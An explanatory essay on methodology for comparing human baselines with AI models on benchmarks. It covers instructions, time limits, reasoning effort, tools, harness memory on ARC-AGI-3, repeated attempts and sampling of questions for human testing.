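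People learn about a test from more than its text. Four buttons on a screen show that there are four possible answers and prevent unreadable ones. A tutorial may let people practice and ask questions. Even the test's name can help. *VRIQ* (2026) told its twenty adult volunteers that they would see "visual reasoning IQ puzzles", each with four options. Anyone who has taken an IQ test will know from this to look for a hidden rule. People also try to work out what the tester wants, and they may suspect a trick if a question seems too easy.

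The same instruction can convey different amounts to a person and a model. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, including exams, puzzles and often questions from earlier benchmarks. An instruction such as "choose the figure that completes the pattern" may therefore resemble thousands of questions in a model's training data, while a person may be seeing such a question for the first time.

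Occasionally, giving people the same text as the models would spoil the test. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) studied whether language models could solve problems that people solve by picturing letters and other shapes. The researchers worried that if people saw a "d" on the screen, the printed shape would influence the "d" they imagined. They therefore played recorded instructions to the 100 human participants and changed the wording to make the letters clear, as in "Imagine a B, as in Bravo." Participants could replay the recordings as often as they needed. These instructions differed from the models' in both wording and medium, but they probably made the comparison fairer.

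I would not want to settle the matter by a general rule, and Millière and Rathkopf don't offer one about wording either.

They ask that people and models face similar demands, much as psychologists try to design "species-fair" comparisons between humans and other animals. This can require wording the instructions differently for people and models.

### Trained people and untrained models

A dispute over a text-only grammar test shows what can happen when only the people or only the models get to practice. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty" (an invented example). The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" has to agree with "keys", even though other nouns come between them. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

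Andrew Lampinen reexamined the comparison in 2022. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few solved examples in the models' prompts to stand in for the people's training, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

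A few examples in a prompt are not equivalent to a training session, so the second comparison may not have been perfectly fair. But it shows that the models' low scores depended heavily on the lack of an introduction to the task, and that the original result was weak evidence of a human advantage in grammar.

Lampinen also argued that a language model given no examples may not answer at all. It has learned to continue all kinds of text, and an exam question might plausibly be followed by a blank line for the student or a joke about the exam. This objection is weaker for current models, which developers train to answer questions. But even those models need the prompt to specify whether a half-hidden cup counts.

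### One question per person

Researchers can also make the conditions more equal by giving people no practice. In the text-only study *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave each person a single test question and no feedback. Four more questions, included to check that the tasks were fair, came afterwards, so they could not influence the first answer. The researchers collected 597 responses through Mechanical Turk and excluded 93 people who had finished implausibly fast.

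Webson and colleagues asked people and models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and varied the instructions for both. Some instructions described the task properly, some described a different task, some were irrelevant remarks, and in some cases there were no instructions. In one example, the passage explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence stated that a female rabbit is called a buck. A misleading instruction asked whether the two texts had many similar words. The right answer to that question is yes, but the answer to the underlying task is no, so a participant's reply shows which task they were doing.

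People generally did what the misleading instructions asked. Several of the models tended to do the underlying task anyway, although GPT-4 behaved more like people. With irrelevant instructions, people and models behaved much more alike. When the only instruction was a complaint about English inflections, people chose the right answer for the underlying task 79% of the time, and the models scored between 67% and 83%. Researchers had previously assumed that people would do badly without useful instructions, and took the models' success as a sign that they didn't read prompts as people do.

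The models in this study are now old, but the finding about people still matters for human baselines. People can guess from the materials alone what a tester wants, so a high human score doesn't prove that the instructions were clear. When the instructions are clear but wrong, people may follow them and lose points.

A small pilot study suggests that practice with feedback can even override written instructions. The eight undergraduates in its feedback group each answered 32 questions and learned after each one whether their answer was right. One of them, who had been told to judge whether one sentence paraphrased another, noticed that the feedback didn't fit those instructions and worked out the real task. A model given the same written instructions but no feedback would lack most of what that student had learned.

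Webson and colleagues concede that asking each person only one question is contrived, since psychologists usually give participants a few practice questions first. They agree with Lampinen that tests with examples are probably a better way to find out what models can do. Testing without examples is still useful for measuring how well someone follows instructions.

### Small changes with unknown effects

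Researchers often change only a sentence or two when they adapt human instructions for models. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gave models text-only questions about irony, metaphor, white lies and other indirect uses of language, with almost the same instructions as an earlier human experiment. It added the heading "Task:" and replaced the final sentence, "Please answer as quickly as possible", with one listing the available answers, such as 1, 2, 3 or 4.

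Removing the request for speed from the models' instructions was reasonable. The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer number instead of having them write a reply, so the request would have served no purpose. It may well have affected the people, however, because hurried readers are more likely to miss an ironic remark. Keeping the sentence for both would have made the wording identical but still put time pressure only on the people.

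The added instructions in a study of vision-language models may have mattered more. For *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about photographs. The descriptions offered in these questions contained errors, so the best response was to reject them. Some prompts had a second part asking whether the first question contained a mistake. The researchers gave the same questions to 120 undergraduates, each of whom saw three images with four prompts per image.

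The students also received instructions of their own. They were to answer by instinct, because there were "no fixed answers", and not to change earlier answers. They saw examples of how to answer the two-part questions, but still often gave incomplete answers. Liu and colleagues report that the students resisted sycophancy better than GPT-4o, but were more prone to "authority bias", the paper's term for trusting a flawed question.

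Noticing a false description takes a second look, and an instruction to answer by instinct discourages one. The instruction could therefore have produced some of the students' apparent trust in authority. The study can't show whether it did, because every student received the same instructions. If half of them had been asked to answer carefully instead, comparing the two halves would have shown how much the instruction mattered.

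Recent image and video studies that vary what both people and models receive have mostly changed the context or demonstrations, not the wording of the instructions. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) used a game in which a player identifies the picture that someone else is describing. People and models saw earlier rounds in their original order, in reverse or shuffled, or they saw unrelated rounds or none. Even when both saw the same rounds in original or reverse order, the models' pattern of successes matched the human pattern less closely than two halves of the human group matched each other.

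*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) varied the amount of teaching. An AI system called TAL and a human answered test questions after 12, 24, 36 and 48 instructional videos. Both improved with more videos, and the human stayed ahead. The researchers took the human test themselves, in four sessions, and they warn that the result isn't a representative estimate of human performance. They also seem to have answered the same questions each time, so repetition may explain some of the human improvement.

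### A matched pair of instruction sheets

The table below shows how a researcher might write instructions for the invented test about cups. The two versions contain the same information about the task, each in a form that suits its reader.

| Part | Sheet for people | Prompt for the model | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | You will see a photograph of a table and a question about the cups on it. Choose the correct answer. | You will receive a photograph of a table and a question about the cups on it. Choose the correct answer. | People have used tables and cups all their lives. The model may have trained on similar counting questions. |
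| Definitions | "Left" means left in the photograph as you look at it. Count a cup if you can see any part of it. | "Left" means left in the photograph as the camera sees it. Count a cup if any part of it is visible. | People may forget a definition after fifty questions. The model receives it with every question. |
| Answer format | Click one of the four buttons. | End your reply with a line that contains only A, B, C or D. | Only the model can give an unreadable answer. |
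| Guessing | If you are unsure, choose the most likely answer. Wrong answers carry no penalty. | If you are unsure, choose the most likely answer. Wrong answers carry no penalty. | People may still click at random when they are tired. |
| Reasoning | Work out the answer in any way you like. You don't need to explain it. | You may reason before you answer. Only the last line counts. | The researcher can set the model's reasoning effort, but not a person's. |
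| Solved example | A photograph shows two cups on its left side. A woman across the table has them on her right. The answer is "two", because left means left in the photograph. | The same photograph, answer and explanation. | People study the example once, unless they can reopen it. The model receives it again each time. |

The solved example addresses the most likely misunderstanding, so it is more useful than an ordinary photograph with two cups. The guessing rule prevents the problem that "I don't know" answers caused in the pet-breed experiment. Neither version suggests a method, such as counting from left to right, because that would help anyone who had not already thought of it.

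The sheets can't remove the differences in the last column, and time limits, tools and memory raise further problems. But a researcher can test whether the rewriting affects scores. Before the main test, one group of people could read the sheet written for people and another group the model's prompt, with the same buttons for both. The model could also answer once with each version, keeping only the answer-format line the same so that the program can read its replies. If the scores hardly change, the wording is unlikely to explain a large gap between people and the model. If they change by ten points, the paper should report both results.

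## Which other test conditions differ, and how much do they matter?

Even with well-matched instructions, people and models take a test under different conditions. In the invented test about cups on a table, a person might enlarge the photograph on a tablet, count twice and tap an answer. The model might receive a smaller copy and have to reply at once. The conditions that can differ include time, reasoning effort, tools and scratch paper, zoom and image resolution, whether the content arrives as a picture or text, the number of attempts, memory between steps, and the scoring of unreadable answers. Some of these differences change a score by a few points, and others by more than 50.

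### Time and reasoning effort

How much a time limit affects the human score depends on how long people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first ARC-AGI test and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. A two-minute limit would hardly affect the human score on the first test but would probably lower it sharply on the second. Researchers need to watch a few people work without a limit before they can choose a sensible one.

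Models don't get tired or bored, but their settings determine how much reasoning they do before answering. Researchers choose a reasoning effort and often limit the output length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tokens can't be converted into minutes of human thought, so nobody can set a model's effort to match the two minutes a person had.

More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score. *VRIQ* reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and high effort. On abstract puzzles, its average rose from 67.3% at medium to 70.9% at high. On puzzles built from real-world objects, it rose by less than a point, to 67.0%. At high effort, the model scored 15 points higher on completing abstract sequences but about 5 points lower on three-dimensional shapes. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain some of these changes. The comparison also leaves out the model with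 reasoning switched off, which could affect scores far more than the step from medium to high.

### StateSight: unhurried people and hurried models

*StateSight* gave people unlimited time to think but allowed the models almost no reasoning. In the first of its three tasks, the test-taker sees a flat pattern of six lettered squares that would fold into a cube and must identify the letter that would end up opposite the highlighted one. The second task is to count the blocks in a group of towers, including the hidden blocks that hold up the visible ones. The third is to count the separate gray regions in a grid of 100 cells, where cells that touch only at a corner do not connect.

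The thirty adults answered 20 questions of each kind on laptops. They could zoom in but could not draw, use a calculator or look anything up. The two models answered 300 questions of each kind. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off, low image detail and a 128-token output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 ran with thinking off, low effort and a 64-token output limit. The prompt asked both models for only the answer.

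| Task | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube nets | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Cube towers | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Connected grids | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

People and models both submitted only an answer, which the paper calls "comparable answer-only conditions", but the people could do any amount of work in their heads first. Someone who lost count of the gray regions could start again, whereas a model without reasoning had to produce the number almost immediately. GPT-5.5's score may also be lower because it was tested with OpenAI's low-detail image setting, which gives the model a reduced version of the picture.

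By contrast, people would probably have scored well above 64.3% if they had been allowed to draw, because they could have crossed off each gray region on a printout as they counted it.

A second experiment gives some idea of what the models might have gained from more room to respond. On 30 questions of each kind, they were asked to write out a derivation and an explanation along with the answer. GPT-5.5 scored 50.0%, 30.0% and 23.3% on the three tasks, each slightly below its score on the full set. Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 63.3% on the cube nets and 30.0% on the grids, but fell to 16.7% on the towers.

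The paper warns that Claude's higher scores may come from the choice of questions or from chance. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the grid results, because Claude got nine of 30 right and would have got about two at its earlier rate. The questions don't seem to have been unusually easy either, since GPT-5.5 did no better on them than on the full set. Writing out the steps therefore probably helped Claude with the grids, although its score was still less than half the human score.

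The most common mistake was misreading the picture, which more reasoning might not have fixed. In an automatic sorting of the 180 written derivations, 72 were classed as misreading the picture, 41 as faulty reasoning and 64 as correct. The models also had trouble with many of the questions that people found hard. Both models missed 16 of the 22 questions that fewer than 70% of people got right, but only five of the 19 that at least 80% got right.

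The 36-point gap between people and GPT-5.5 on the grids is good evidence that the model, answering at once and at low image detail, does much worse than adults who take their time, but only weak evidence about what it can do with reasoning switched on. Running it at high effort and full image detail on the 60 questions that the people answered would test this at little expense.

Unreadable answers did not contribute to the gap, because both models gave a valid letter or number every time. On other tests they can change the score. Suppose ten of the model's 200 replies in the cup test contain no recognizable answer. The model scores 62% (124 out of 200) if the researcher counts them as wrong, and 65% (124 out of 190) if the researcher leaves them out. StateSight counted blank and invalid answers as wrong for both people and models. But a model that reaches its output limit halfway through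 an explanation has failed for a different reason from a person who skips a question, so papers should report how many answers were blank or invalid.

### Tools, scratch paper and zoom

VRIQ also measured how much tools can help a model. It tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on all 1,391 puzzles, with and without the ability to run code and crop, enlarge or rotate the picture. The tools raised its average from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles with real-world objects and from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract ones.

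Tools raised o3's accuracy most on two kinds of puzzle with real-world objects. Its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 91.8% on rotated figures and from 48.6% to 96.4% on three-dimensional visualization. People scored 96.7% on a sample of the visualization puzzles, so o3 trailed them by 48 points without tools and roughly tied with them when it had tools. On abstract three-dimensional puzzles, o3 reached only 35.2% even with tools.

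The experiment can't show which tool made the difference. With tools, o3 could manipulate the picture, do more computing before it answered, and write programs, for example to compare two shapes cell by cell. *VRIQ* therefore treats the tools as a group and makes no claim about the effect of cropping or rotating alone.

Some of these tools only give a model abilities that people already have. People can lean closer to a screen or tilt their heads, so it seems fair to let a model enlarge and rotate the picture, but people can't run a program over the pixels. A researcher comparing unaided visual reasoning could let the model zoom and rotate but not run any other code. If the question is who would do a job better, both sides should have the tools they would use at work, which for people would include a pencil and probably a computer.

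Zooming helps only if the detail is still in the picture. Suppose a cup half hidden behind a jug appears as a strip 30 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the photograph to 500 pixels wide before the model receives it, the strip becomes less than 4 pixels wide, and the model may well miss it. A person who zooms into the original will see the cup easily. Researchers can remove this difference by showing people the same shrunken version.

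### The same content as a picture or as text

Sometimes a model receives a written version of what people see. To measure how much text can help, VRIQ gave three models both the pictures and written descriptions for 209 puzzles. The descriptions listed what was in each picture without hinting at the rule or the answer.

When given correct text descriptions of the pictures, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 38.3% to 66.7% at completing sequences. GPT-4o, which could already describe the pictures well, gained only 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of puzzle. This experiment didn't include the newest models in the study. The small model's gain suggests that it had trouble reading the pictures, although text may also be easier for it to reason about. If a model gets a correct description and people get only the picture, only the people have to work out what the picture shows.

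Presenting a task as text can also make it harder. Most people can see at a glance that a colored grid is symmetric, but few could tell from a list of several thousand color numbers. Giving people the model's text version just to equalize conditions would therefore be pointless.

### ARC-AGI-3: ten strangers per game

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, people and models play small puzzle games with no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and watches what changes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player discovered earlier. The games never use letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so cultural knowledge should help little.

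The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, with ten people for each game it kept. They received no briefing and had one attempt at each game, although they could restart the level they were on. In a 90-minute session, people tried about nine games. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

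The time limits probably affected the results less than the pay did. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the time limit. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved in a fixed session, so it made sense to leave a hard game and try an easier one. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with minimal engagement, but it may have missed others who left hard games early for the same reason.

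*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is partly a result of how the foundation chose them. It tested 414 candidate games and considered a game only if at least two of its ten players completed every level. Games that failed this check went back to their developers. The 100% figure therefore means that someone could solve each game at first sight, not that a typical person could solve them all.

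The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If that person needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people. Suppose that the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that needs 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that never completes the level scores 0. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so a model can think at length between moves without losing points.

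Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes only the first three levels, at the human pace, scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are very low even under this strict formula, since a model that completed only the first, deliberately easy level of every five-level game at the human pace would have scored 6.7%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

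Unlike the human players, the models received each frame as text and had to stop once they had used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the cutoff's effect negligible, because a model that slow would score at most 4% for the level anyway. But a model stopped on the second level also cannot attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

The foundation argues that the text format wasn't the main obstacle either. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the official software and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it run code to search its own history. The model could evidently play that game from text. On another game it scored 0.0% with both, so the format may still have been a problem there.

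### Should a model remember what it was thinking?

In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official software had made its models look much worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the 25 public games and 7.8% on the unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores largely to the model's lack of memory.

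After every move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. Since a frame has 4,096 cells, the record could hold about 42 frames at most. One level of a public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before finishing it.

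OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, instead of dropping old material. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI also estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. This is below the 100% human baseline because the baseline comes from the middle performer among those who finished a level, while people who didn't finish get zero for it. Squaring the ratio also further lowers the score of anyone slower than the baseline. If the estimate is right, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 10 points below the average tester with the new settings and about 35 points below with the old ones.

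OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the ARC Prize foundation found an even larger effect when it tested the next model in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's results for two harnesses on the non-public games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

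| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. More effort seems to help most when the model has to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,100. Over 55 games, the cheaper run still cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt before bonuses.

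Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and makes the model choose what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games this way. In March, the foundation had also compared a model without special help to someone entering the testing center for the first time, with no preparation or external tools.

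That comparison works for preparation and tools, but not for memory. People in a testing center remember why they pressed the last key. To match the Standard harness, a human test would need a new player after every move, who could read the previous players' notes but not ask them questions. Nobody in the human study played this way. People who did would almost certainly need more actions, and they might fail to solve some games that the study's participants solved.

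OpenAI defends retained reasoning on the grounds that it trains its models to work this way and deploys them this way in its products. The settings contain no advice about the games, unlike a harness designed for them. Still, they may give a model more memory than a person has. The human testers had no scratch pad, and few people could recall the coordinates of everything they saw ten minutes earlier. A model's stored reasoning is closer to written notes. Even on the Standard harness, Astra kept notes of exact positions and planned moves in its own shorthand.

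The Provider Adapter seems the closer match for a comparison with people, because losing one's train of thought after every move is a much greater handicap than playing without a notepad. Giving the human players pencil and paper would make the conditions more similar still. The Standard harness has an advantage for comparing models from different companies, because they all face the same interface. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings. The Decoder reports that he found this acceptable if the settings and cost are clear. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

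The choice of harness still matters for the newest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Gemini practically reached the human baseline with the adapter but got only about halfway there on the Standard harness.

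### Purpose-built harnesses and second attempts

Other harnesses do much more than preserve a model's memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a program that simulates the game, check it against the game so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems built on similar ideas that scored between 99% and 100% on the public games in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

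ARC Prize excludes public-game results from its official ranking because developers can study those games while building their systems. It also objects that a specially designed harness contains some of its designers' problem-solving, so the score partly measures the designers. The human testers had no such help. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, it described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that the human testers had no code interpreter.

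For their best result, Zeng and colleagues also allowed a second attempt at some games. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Claude Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80. The higher of the two scores counted. The human testers had a single attempt, and no stronger player replayed their low-scoring games.

Extra attempts can raise a score considerably even if the player doesn't improve. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a game on each attempt, it will solve half the games on average with one attempt, but three-quarters if the better of two attempts counts. If the model starts afresh each time, the fair comparison would be the better score from two different people, because one person playing twice would remember the first attempt.

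### Limiting people instead

Researchers can limit people's time or memory instead of giving models more. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) limited people's viewing time to find out whether they make the same mistakes as image-recognition programs when someone alters a picture slightly to mislead the program. People who have time to study such a picture usually still recognize what it shows.

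In the experiment, people saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern that interrupted further processing. They then chose quickly between two categories, such as cat and dog. Such a short glimpse leaves no time to move the eyes around the picture and little time for the brain to revise its first impression, which brings human vision closer to the programs of the time, which processed a picture in a single pass. The researchers also added a stage to the programs that imitated how the eye blurs whatever is away from the center of its gaze.

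Image alterations that misled many different programs also shifted people's choices toward the wrong category when viewing time was limited. With unlimited time, the researchers would probably have found a much smaller effect and might have concluded that human vision doesn't share this weakness. The result applies to first impressions, and the 2018 paper rightly includes "time-limited" in its title.

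A similar test could help explain the StateSight gap. One group of people could see each grid of gray cells for two seconds and answer immediately, while another took as long as it liked. If the hurried group's score fell to around GPT-5.5's 28.3%, much of the original gap would probably come from people having time to count carefully. If the hurried group still scored around 60%, lack of time to reason would be a much less convincing explanation for the model's lower score.

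## Which questions should people answer if they cannot answer them all?

Testing people on every question in a benchmark can be impractical because they get tired and usually expect to be paid, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people solve the colored-grid puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test. Participants took about 29 minutes on average for five of the harder puzzles, so one person would need about 38 hours for all 400 of them.

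A few researchers have people answer every question. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicting information in images and text, takes its human score from seven specialists who each answered the whole benchmark. Most researchers select some of the questions, as the StateSight researchers did for their 60-item packet, so the human score depends partly on which questions they choose.

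### Random, stratified and hand-picked samples

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 300 easy and 700 hard. People would get 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, or 70.5% overall. But the researchers can only afford to test people on 40 questions.

In a simple random sample, every question has the same chance of selection. A sample of 40 questions will include 28 hard ones on average, but it could easily include only 25, which would raise the expected human score to 73.1%. These errors average out over many samples, but researchers usually draw only one.

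A stratified sample removes this kind of luck, because the researchers decide in advance how many questions to draw from each group. They can copy the benchmark's proportions, with 12 easy questions and 28 hard ones. Or they can draw 20 of each, which gives a more reliable score for the smaller group but makes the sample's mix differ from the benchmark's. Either way, they should draw at random within each group.

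Hand-picked questions are fine for checking whether a task makes sense, but they are a poor basis for a human score. Researchers tend to pick questions that are clear, interesting or easy to explain, and people probably do better on those. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how likely each question was to be picked.

### Reweighting the human score

If the sample's mix differs from the benchmark's, researchers can correct the human score with a weighted average:

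H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Here h is human accuracy on one split, such as the easy questions, and w is that split's share of the benchmark. The shares add up to 1.

With 20 easy and 20 hard questions, the plain average in the example is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60%, or 77.5%. Weighted by the benchmark's own shares of easy and hard questions, the average is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or 70.5%. A model that gets 74% of the full benchmark right is 3.5 points below the first figure and 3.5 points above the second, even though people's answers are the same in both. The model scores higher than people only if hard questions get more than 60% of the weight.

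The human and model scores should be calculated with the same category weights. Some papers average a model's accuracy over categories, counting each category equally however many questions it has. In that case, if people answered the same number of questions from each category, their overall accuracy is already comparable to the model's, and reweighting only the human score would create a mismatch.

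Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of answers. If people had answered 35 easy questions and five hard ones, 70% of the reweighted score would depend on those five.

### VRIQ: 30 puzzles from each group

*VRIQ* tested people on an equal number of puzzles from each group in the benchmark. Its 1,391 puzzles fall into five categories, each with an abstract and a real-world ("natural") version, and the researchers drew 30 puzzles from each of these ten groups. Twenty unpaid volunteers, aged 18 to 55 and with mixed academic backgrounds, each answered 30 of the 300 puzzles in a single session, with no time limit, practice questions or feedback. Two people answered each puzzle, so every group has 60 human answers.

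People answered 90.3% of the abstract puzzles and 97.7% of the natural ones correctly. The table shows how the abstract scores of people and of the best model on these puzzles change when each category is weighted by its size.

| Category | Abstract puzzles in the benchmark | People | GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 210 | 85.0% | 44.8% |
| Figure rotation | 198 | 93.3% | 84.8% |
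| Matrix prediction | 141 | 88.3% | 80.1% |
| Odd one out | 106 | 91.7% | 65.1% |
| Sequence completion | 133 | 93.3% | 79.7% |
| Average, equal weights | | 90.3% | 70.9% |
| Average, weighted by size | | 90.0% | 69.8% |

The human score falls by only about 0.3 points, because people did almost equally well in every category. The model's score falls by 1.1 points, because its weakest category is also the largest. On the natural puzzles, reweighting barely changes the human score (97.6%) but raises GPT-5.6 Sol's from 67.0% to 69.0%. These changes are too small to matter for a gap of 20 points or more. The published averages also use equal weights for both humans and models, so they can be compared directly.

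A larger problem is that the models answered all 1,391 puzzles, while people answered only 300. In the largest group, people saw 30 of 210 puzzles. If those 30 happened to be easier than the rest, the human score is too high, and reweighting by category won't reveal it. The researchers already have the models' answers to the same 300 puzzles, so they could check this with very little extra work.

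### H-ARC: five puzzles each

LeGris and colleagues covered every question without exhausting anyone by dividing the questions among many people. The first ARC-AGI test has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. In each task, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of example grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers used Mechanical Turk to recruit 784 people for the training tasks and 948 for the evaluation tasks. A program gave each person five random tasks from one set, though some of the first participants got ten. About ten to twelve people attempted each task.

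People had three attempts per task and were told after each one whether it was right. They solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. The gap was almost the same after one attempt, when they had solved 59.9% and 47.8%. A model that solved 70% of the evaluation tasks would therefore beat people on those tasks, but would seem to do worse than people if its score were compared with the training figure.

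Different people attempted the two sets, and many left early, including about a quarter of those given the evaluation tasks. If people tend to leave when they get a hard puzzle, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair mix of answers. LeGris and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores twice, first as if those who left would have failed all their remaining tasks and then as if they would have solved them all. This gave ranges of 73.3% to 77.2% for the training tasks and 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. The ranges don't overlap, so people leaving early can't account for the whole difference. The researchers couldn't determine what explains the rest. The evaluation tasks have larger grids, but among those tasks, grid size had almost no relation to how many people succeeded.

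An earlier study put human accuracy at 83.8% on 40 training tasks chosen "semi-randomly", 7.6 points above the figure for all 400. Because the tasks vary in difficulty, average accuracy on a random 40 would typically differ from the overall average by about three points, so chance alone is a rather unlikely explanation for the gap. The way the tasks were chosen, or differences in the participants or the procedure, may have contributed.

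### Scoring models on the questions people saw

If people answer only a subset of the questions, the simplest safeguard is to score the models on that subset too. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people on the exact questions and wordings that models receive. If that is impossible, the mismatch in questions is surely one of the differences that *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting.

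*RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 narrow hearing abilities, such as locating a sound or remembering a list, with 5,306 questions about speech, music and other sounds (the appendix gives a total of about 6,000). For the human baseline, Jin and colleagues drew 20 questions for each ability, 640 in all, and recruited 24 adults with normal hearing. Each person got 100 questions, so every question received between two and five answers. Jin and colleagues then recalculated the scores of all 26 models on the same 640 questions.

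People scored 63.3% overall, behind six of the models. One of these was Kimi-Audio, which scored 64.0% on the subset. Its published scores for the full benchmark average 58.7%, which would have put it below people. GPT-4o-Audio scored 61.5% on the subset but 63.4% on the full benchmark, which would have put it barely above people. The score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly changed. People would have ranked seventh either way, but behind a different set of six models.

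Some of these shifts may come from weighting, because the full-benchmark scores seem to weight every question equally, while the subset scores weight every narrow ability equally. But the questions also differed. The 21 open models averaged 65.7% on all the questions about finding a common rule or property, but about 87% on the 20 that people heard. The full set contains an easy kind of question, on which these models averaged 83.9%, and a hard kind, on which they averaged 47.7%, and the sample seems to consist largely of the easy kind. It would therefore be misleading to compare people's 76.9% on these 20 questions with a model's score on the full set.

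The same problem arose for individual participants in a text-only study, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026). Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations to classify "they" in 174 Reddit comments as referring to a group, one specific person, or no one in particular, as in "any expert who knows their field". To limit fatigue, each person saw only one of four overlapping blocks of 48 comments.

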